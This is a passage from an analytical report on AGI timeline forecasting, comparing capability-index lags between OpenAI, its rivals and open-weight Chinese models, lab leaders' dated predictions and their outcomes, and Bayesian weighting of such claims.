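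Such differences arise partly because laboratories concentrate on different skills. Ho and colleagues compared each model's benchmark scores with those predicted from its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two laboratories with equal index scores can therefore differ widely in a particular skill. If progress towards AGI depends mainly on automating research, a lead in programming may matter more than a lead on the index.

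### Two readings of a narrow lead

The close scores may mean that laboratories share most of what they need. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong considers a claim that the top model's lead over the other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%. He argues that if the ECI is the right measure, AI models are no longer a winner-take-all business and are becoming more like a commodity.

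Percentage leads on the index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. A 10-point lead is 6.7% of GPT-5's score of 150, but it would be 20% if Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 and kept the same spacing. Gaps in points or months are safer to compare.

The September scores allow a more direct test of how much depends on one company. For each OpenAI record, the table shows how long another laboratory took to release a model that scored at least as high. It leaves out five smaller advances.

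| OpenAI record | Score | First rival to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 months |
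| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

OpenAI has set 12 records since February 2024, and the median delay before a rival matched each one was 3.4 months. The delay after o3 was long partly because the cut-off requires a full match, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three months. The rivals were three different companies. If OpenAI had released nothing since early 2024 and the others had carried on as they did, the best available score would usually have been a few months behind its actual level, and by June 2026 it would have been the same.

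That condition is doubtful for reasoning models, because OpenAI's first ones showed everyone else that the approach worked. Without them, rivals might have taken much longer than four months. The condition is more plausible for later records, since several laboratories had working reasoning models by early 2025. So losing a single laboratory would probably not delay AGI by much, unless AGI requires another new method that only one laboratory has found.

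The other reading is that the benchmarks are too easy to tell the best models apart. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Under the index's formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% corresponds to about one ECI point, while raising it from 98% to 99% corresponds to about 17 points, more than a year of progress. A few ambiguous questions can therefore hide a large difference between models near the top of the scale. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model can't be expected to score more than about 98%.

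Harder benchmarks reduce this problem, but Ho and colleagues point out that few models do well on the newest ones, so estimates of their difficulty are very uncertain and probably too high. The best models' scores depend most on these benchmarks.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation, however. If it were compressing the top scores, the best score should also have stopped rising, but it has continued to rise by 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's result also shows that the index can still register a sizeable gain. Saturation and estimation error are good reasons to ignore differences of one or two points, but they don't explain why rivals keep matching OpenAI's records within a few months. Unreleased models are a more serious problem for this evidence, because a laboratory could be well ahead internally without affecting the index.

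To get from the index to a date, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizon. The logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, which explains 85% of the variation between models. Extending the capability trend from late 2025, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 14 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end, about four times as long as rivals have typically needed to match an OpenAI record. The projection also does not establish how long a horizon AGI requires.

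## How far open-weight and Chinese models follow behind

The leading laboratories usually match one another's records within a few months. Behind them is a group of developers, mostly Chinese and mostly with much less compute, that publish their models as open weights. A forecaster who has a date for the first AGI can estimate when this group will reach it with a simple rule:

follower's date = leader's date + lag

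Published estimates of how far open-weight and Chinese models lag behind run from a few weeks to 14 months. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests used and in how the lag is counted. Whether the rule holds depends on how these models catch up.

### Lags on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, open models took an average of 3.5 months to match a score that a closed model had already reached, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about one month to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The average may understate the lag because it leaves out scores that no open model had reached yet.

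In 2026 Epoch AI used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and calculated how much time had passed since the best closed model was no better than it, allowing for statistical error. The average was four months. This rule favours open models, because it counts an open model as level if it beats the closed one in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score, the average rises to six months. That is close to the seven months implied by the 8-point gap, so the treatment of ties explains much of the difference between the four-month and seven-month figures. The increase from three months in the earlier estimate to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, since the method changed and the earlier interval already included four.

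Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. That average was twice the lag of open models in general, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open. Two differences between the estimates help explain this: the open group also included Meta's Llama models, and the Chinese estimate treated scores as equal only if they were within one point. In 2026 the best open models on the index were all Chinese, so the newer figure of four or six months applies to Chinese developers too.

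### Tests by government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, evaluates Chinese models under the Trump administration's AI plan. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI combines results much as Epoch AI does, but it uses individual questions instead of average scores and gives each field equal weight. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's.

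CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. V4's scores varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
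| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 kept up on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the two non-public ones. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. SPAR (2026) compared 194 self-reported scores with independent ones and found that laboratories' own figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American laboratories. Five points would not explain V4's 16-point deficit on PortBench, so DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably mattered more.

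The estimated lag also depends on when the count starts. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5, the model that V4 matched, while Epoch AI's 2026 rule counts from the day a significantly better model than the one matched appeared. Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, so under Epoch AI's rule the same finding would put V4 about five months behind at most.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in skill at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require ten years' experience in security. It also tested models on simulated networks, including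 "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been among the best models for cyberattacks. V4's lag there was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

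GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because many people have measured it. The blogger yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and quotes Z.ai's claim about coding.

| Source | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
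| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Four fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but the GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly. GLM-5.2 scored no better than V4 on PortBench, so the gap may not have narrowed.

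Moonshot AI's Kimi models show a similar pattern. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests but solved fewer real programming problems than Claude Opus 4 (56% against 67%), which was more than five months older. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3's reported benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with American models released seven to 49 days earlier. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. It completed 17 steps of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the American models did so for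 20 of them on average. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI gave a lag in months for either Kimi model.

AISI had warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The best-supported estimate of the lag in broad capability is six to eight months, based on tests that the trailing developers did not choose.

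Some of the organisations that describe this gap have an interest in it. CAISI's duties include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Anthropic, which published a paper on American and Chinese leadership in May 2026, competes with Chinese developers and has argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China. That policy is easier to defend if the American lead is real and governments can extend it. In measurements published that month, Epoch AI put open models four to six months behind and CAISI put V4 eight months behind. These results support the claim that the lead is real, but they do not test whether governments can extend it.

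### How followers catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. In a hypothetical example, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) each would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens. Answers that spell out the reasoning are the most valuable, because the follower's model also learns the steps that lead to a result.

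DeepSeek compared distillation with independent training in its paper on the reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. The same base model solved 73% when it was trained on R1's answers instead.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. A distilled model can learn only from questions that the stronger model will answer, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. K3's developers may therefore have had few answers to copy. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

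Followers can also read published methods, hire people from the leading laboratory, steal its model or do their own research. Staff who change employers may be especially useful because they know which experiments failed, and papers rarely report that. These routes have different implications for a forecast:

| Route | What a quick catch-up shows | If the leader stops releasing models |
|---|---|---|
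| Distillation | The leader's answers are enough to teach the skill | The route closes |
| Theft | The leader's security is weak | It stays open if thieves can reach internal models |
| Published methods | The step is easy once someone has described it | It stays open until publication stops too |
| Staff movement | The step is easy for people who have seen it done | It stays open |
| Own research | The step is within common reach | It stays open |

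A follower that copies an answer or a file reveals almost nothing about how hard the leader's next step will be.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored 132.3 on the index in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, slightly above the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months older. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute. Its estimate that Sonnet used eight times as much is much less certain. An eightfold reduction in six months is equivalent to about 55-fold a year, near the top of the published estimates of catch-up progress.

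In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. It said that this figure left out earlier research. The figure became famous, and many people took it for the whole cost of building the model. Critics objected that DeepSeek must have spent far more on chips, salaries and experiments, which is compatible with what DeepSeek reported.

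DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is credible for what it covers. Epoch AI's compute estimate implies that each chip did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate that is roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models imply nearer $1 million at V3's cost per operation, which is still cheap. A forecaster can conclude that repeating a known step costs little, but finding the next one also means paying for all the failed experiments that the $5.6 million leaves out.

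R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini and one month after the full o1. In a later edition of Epoch AI's index, it scored 139.3, above o1-mini but below o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but likewise says it did not fully catch up.

OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included text written by OpenAI's models. Independent research explains DeepSeek's progress on reasoning better than copying does. OpenAI had not published its training method and hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had little to copy. DeepSeek also published its own method, based on reinforcement learning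 on problems whose answers a program can check, and other researchers reproduced parts of it.

Still, DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked. R1 is evidence that a capable laboratory with modest compute could take this step within months of learning it was possible, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek would have taken it first.

### When the follower rule fails

If the leader's date is uncertain by years, an error of two or three months in the lag hardly matters. A change in the lag can matter much more, and the most likely cause is that the leader speeds up. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the leader is 42 index points short of AGI and a follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. Both gain 14 points a year. Then the leader doubles its pace at the start of 2028, perhaps by using its own AI for research:

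| Case | Leader reaches AGI | Follower that copies each advance | Follower that keeps its own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | January 2030 | July 2030 | July 2030 |
| Leader doubles its pace in 2028 | January 2029 | July 2029 | July 2030 |

When the leader speeds up, a follower that copies it stays six months behind, while one that relies on its own research falls 18 months behind. Past lags cannot show which would happen, because both followers lag by six months until then.

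Withholding models makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. If a leader stops releasing models in January 2028, a follower six months behind will match its last public model in July. The measured lag then falls to zero, although the leader may be further ahead than before. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures may understate the gap because leading laboratories do not always release their best models. Even with an ordinary release delay of four months, a follower six months behind the public models is ten months behind the internal ones.

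A shortage of compute need not keep a follower behind for long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a given model once better methods and its own growth have made up the factor of ten:

lag in years = ln(10) / ln(yearly fall in compute needed × yearly growth of follower's compute)

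| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year | Lag if it stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

Lags of six to eight months fit the faster catch-up rates, but only weakly confirm them, because the studies that estimated those rates include models from the same followers. The calculation also treats total spending as if it all went to one training run.

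Stopping the growth of a follower's compute would add only two or three months to its lag if catch-up is fast, but more than a year if it is slow. This matters for Chinese developers, whom Epoch AI expects to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If these developers mainly distil American models, fast catch-up would last only while those models remain available to copy. A leader that withheld its models while its government restricted chip exports could therefore lengthen the lag far more than either measure would alone.

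## Laboratory leaders' dated predictions and their results

A date for the followers depends on a date for the leader, and the people who run the leading laboratories have named several. Some of their deadlines have now passed:

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, though true of some teams |
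| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | First half arguable, second half probably missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open, but behind the pace it needs |
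| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | January 2030 | Open |

### Three predictions for 2025

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant, which affects how far off the prediction was.

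The prediction was far off for code in general. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates could be much too low and the true figures would still fall short of 90%.

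Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, read Amodei's claim charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), he estimated from public statements and conversations with staff that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's figure closer to 90%, but most people don't count those. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which journalists reported, but he then added that this held "on many teams".

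Greenblatt read "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, and thought 9 to 15 months more realistic. Even that may have been too short. Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Anthropic's own figure was about 80% in mid-2026. Greenblatt also guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit on this question, which means giving a little over twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei gave a 35% chance that the prediction would fail, Greenblatt would have needed to give a little over 70%. One such result is weak evidence of which of them forecasts better.

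The twelve-month prediction can hardly fail, because Amodei only said "may". It has also held up better. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had saved Amodei's words for a year, expecting to laugh at them, concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines by then. But he pointed out that much of this code belongs to programs nobody would otherwise have written. If a team still writes its usual 100 lines and AI adds 900 for such programs, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the team's work.

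Altman hedged his claim more, writing only that the first agents "may" start working alongside people during 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025). By Wiblin's account, most people still found agents too unreliable to use that October. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called them slop. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and in December tens of thousands of programmers, including Karpathy, decided that agents now worked. The first agents therefore arguably did join the workforce before the year ended, but it is much harder to argue that they changed what companies produced in 2025.

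The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts both Altman's and Musk's claims as missed. Musk's phrase "smarter than any human" has no agreed test, but almost any reasonable test would give the same verdict. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested completed about half of software tasks that take a person six hours, and models did worse on messier work.

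Of the 11 forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger, five have a final verdict and only one of those came true: Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That 20% is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts come true, because the site features the most attention-grabbing claims, and bold claims with short deadlines are graded first. The verdicts also depend on the test used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site checks this against the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The rise shows that the advice was bad, but not whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

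### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" is the boldest of the predictions still open. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

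Anthropic gave its date in March 2025, when it advised the White House on AI policy. But the strength of the claim varies from one statement to the next:

| Date | Statement | Wording | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 or later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about its advice | "we expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
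| March 2025 | The advice itself | "could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | The advice itself | "will be built during this Administration" | By January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

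Whether the predicted date has slipped depends on which March 2025 statement is used for comparison. The blog post gave a range with a midpoint of about January 2027. Fifteen months later, the range in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had a midpoint of about December 2027, which is 11 months later. Compared with what Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, however, the new date is about three months earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that the early date had become an outdated company line that nobody had officially withdrawn.

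Greenblatt wrote *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025) to make Anthropic's prediction checkable before its deadline. He took the company's description of powerful AI to mean that it should be able to do virtually all of AI research, the remote part of research in most other sciences, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Since Anthropic had given no clear probability, he assumed about 50%.

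He then worked backwards from March 2027 to the recognisable stages AI would have to pass through first if progress were fairly smooth. He took these stages from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes until about September 2027 to reach the level Anthropic described. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was at the scenario's level for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to the level Anthropic described, but Anthropic's date allows 17, so he shortened every stage to about 60% of its length.

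| Date | What AI can do at a leading laboratory | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Half of engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours | 1.3-fold |
| March 2026 | Most tasks that take a day | 1.8-fold |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3-fold |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months | About 5-fold |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – |
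| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research | – |
| March 2027 | "Powerful AI" | – |

This schedule requires the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in October to two working weeks in June. That is almost six doublings in eight months, or one every six weeks, but METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row.

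Whether AI reached the March milestone depends on the measure. Greenblatt guessed that a model's time horizon on a laboratory's own tasks is about half its METR figure. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month, which by Greenblatt's guess means at least eight hours, or a working day, on a laboratory's own tasks. But OpenAI's success rates on its real research tasks imply a horizon of only about two hours in autumn 2026, so on that measure AI had still not reached the March milestone. By September, AI was nowhere near many months of work on either measure.

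Even the September milestone was not absurd, though, for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. An AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting mistakes until the program passes. In April 2026 Greenblatt shortened his timelines in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where he put the 50% horizon on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years. In his trials on two large software projects, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work, though the code was poor. He had expected the horizon on these tasks to be about four times METR's figure and now thought it was about 20 times.

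Such tasks are only a small part of AI research, where checking a result often requires an expensive experiment or good judgement. The milestones also refer to tasks picked at random from a laboratory's work. Greenblatt's mistake therefore does not show that Anthropic's schedule was right. But the mistake was large, and he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

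### A goal and an open date

OpenAI set a goal, rather than made a forecast, of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that OpenAI was sharing its internal goals and might be "quite wrong" about the dates.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But that autumn its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. Whether OpenAI met the goal therefore depends on how often an intern has to succeed, and OpenAI chose both the definition and the measurement. Meeting the goal also shows less foresight than correctly predicting what others will do, because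 a company can work towards its own goal.

Hassabis has moved his date earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in autumn 2024 that AGI could come "as soon as 10 years", and by January 2025 he said it was "probably 3–5 years away". In June 2026 he said it was only a few years away. AI Forecast Ledger tracks a different statement of his, that AGI will come in five to ten years, so he could miss the shorter deadline and still meet this one.

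### Outsiders' forecasts

Outsiders mostly expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI, as defined by the institute's demanding test, arrives this century. Nobody can show that this date is too early until 2050, whereas a laboratory leader's prediction of "next year" can be checked within two years. Counting misses therefore favours people who name distant dates. Comparing short-term forecasts is fairer, and outsiders have done badly on those too. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

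Other outsiders also underestimated AI's progress. One of them, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, yet in August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached the benchmark's ceiling by September 2026. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, a model could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. Greenblatt expected AI companies to have about $100 billion in annualised revenue by May 2027, but they passed that by October 2026.

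Outsiders' dates have also been unstable. The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, run by the research group AI Impacts, put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2047. A similar survey a year before had put it at 2060. Many experts lengthened their timelines during 2025, and Wiblin was still finishing a video explaining why when opinion shifted back. Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates later, then earlier. Their median for the harder of the two AGI questions was October 2032 in July 2026 and November 2030 in October. No single model release justifies a two-year change in under three months, unless the July forecast was mostly guesswork.

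Laboratory leaders' wrong forecasts have been too early and outsiders' mostly too late, but the two groups were forecasting different things. Leaders expected AI to change the way people work sooner than it did, while outsiders underestimated its scores on tests with checkable answers. Both errors make sense if AI improves quickly at such tests but takes longer to automate ordinary work, which has unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems. AGI requires progress on ordinary work, so the outsiders' errors about FrontierMath do not make their 2050 forecasts for AGI wrong.

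### Knowledge and motives

Laboratory leaders see models months before the public does and know what training runs are coming, which ought to make them better forecasters. Amodei's prediction about code is a useful test because, on the most generous reading, it concerns his own company and a quantity that its staff could count. Even on that reading, he was wrong by at least several months, and he later overstated how much code AI was already writing. Greenblatt trusts precise figures in Anthropic's formal documents but gives much less weight to Amodei's remarks in interviews.

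Laboratories have an obvious financial reason to exaggerate, because an early date for AGI makes large profits look close. Anthropic published its share prospectus in October 2026. The sale could raise as much as $100 billion and value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed its shares in June. By December Anthropic had also gone public, and people expected OpenAI to follow in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also lists Amodei's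 reputation among its risk factors.

Companies also have reason to be cautious in a prospectus, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic told investors that its growth would probably slow, perhaps sharply. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The same executives may therefore stress speed or safety depending on their audience.

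Fundraising explains calls for a slowdown less well, because such calls are unlikely to attract investors. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, forecasts "broadly superhuman" AI by about the end of 2027 and wants companies to cut the pace of research to a quarter, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. But an early date makes a slowdown seem more urgent, which gives people who want one a different reason to name an early date. Amodei has also asked the industry to slow down, and Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety could bring a political backlash. People who take positions that could hurt their own companies are more likely to be sincere, but that doesn't make their dates right. Anthropic's risk is also limited, because by Mowshowitz's reading it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

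The forecasts that reach the public also come from an unusual group, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a laboratory, and journalists prefer the most striking forecast. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark, whose timelines were as short as the company's official one, though he thought many others there had timelines only somewhat longer. Headline writers can then remove the hedges by changing "may" to "will" and leaving out "on many teams".

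### How far a statement should move a forecast

The effect of all this on a forecast can be calculated with Bayes' rule. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. Then the head of a laboratory says that it is. The forecaster thinks a leader would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true. But a leader with shares to sell and a sincere belief in fast progress might well say so anyway, with probability 0.6. The new belief is

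(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The statement raises the forecaster's belief by only seven points. The important number is the 0.6:

| Chance of the statement if AGI is not near | Belief after hearing it | Belief if the leader doesn't say it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 3% |

With the original numbers, a leader who declined to say that AGI was near would lower the forecast probability from 20% to 6%, a larger change than if the leader had said it. A laboratory that postpones its predicted date therefore deserves more attention than one that repeats it.

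Adding up statements from several leaders is usually wrong because they read the same research, watch the same benchmarks and face similar investors. If five leaders each made the claim independently, the belief would rise from 20% to about 65%. If these shared influences fully explain their agreement, the other four statements add nothing, and the belief stays at 27%, where it was after the first.

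Near-term milestones can be stronger evidence than a leader's statement. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if, by June 2026, AI had made research engineers about three times as fast and usually completed several-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. That change multiplies the odds by about 2.8, compared with 1.5 for the leader's statement in the example.

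## What laboratories report about their own speed-up

Nobody can check a prediction that AGI is two years away until the two years have passed. Laboratories also publish figures about work they have already done with AI, and a forecaster can use those now. They bear on the correction term in the forecasting formula, because a rate of progress measured in past years is too low if AI has since begun to speed up AI research. The figures differ greatly in what they count:

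| Laboratory | Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI generates 50% of new code | 2026 | Code |
| Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Code |
| Anthropic | Engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2021–2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Code |
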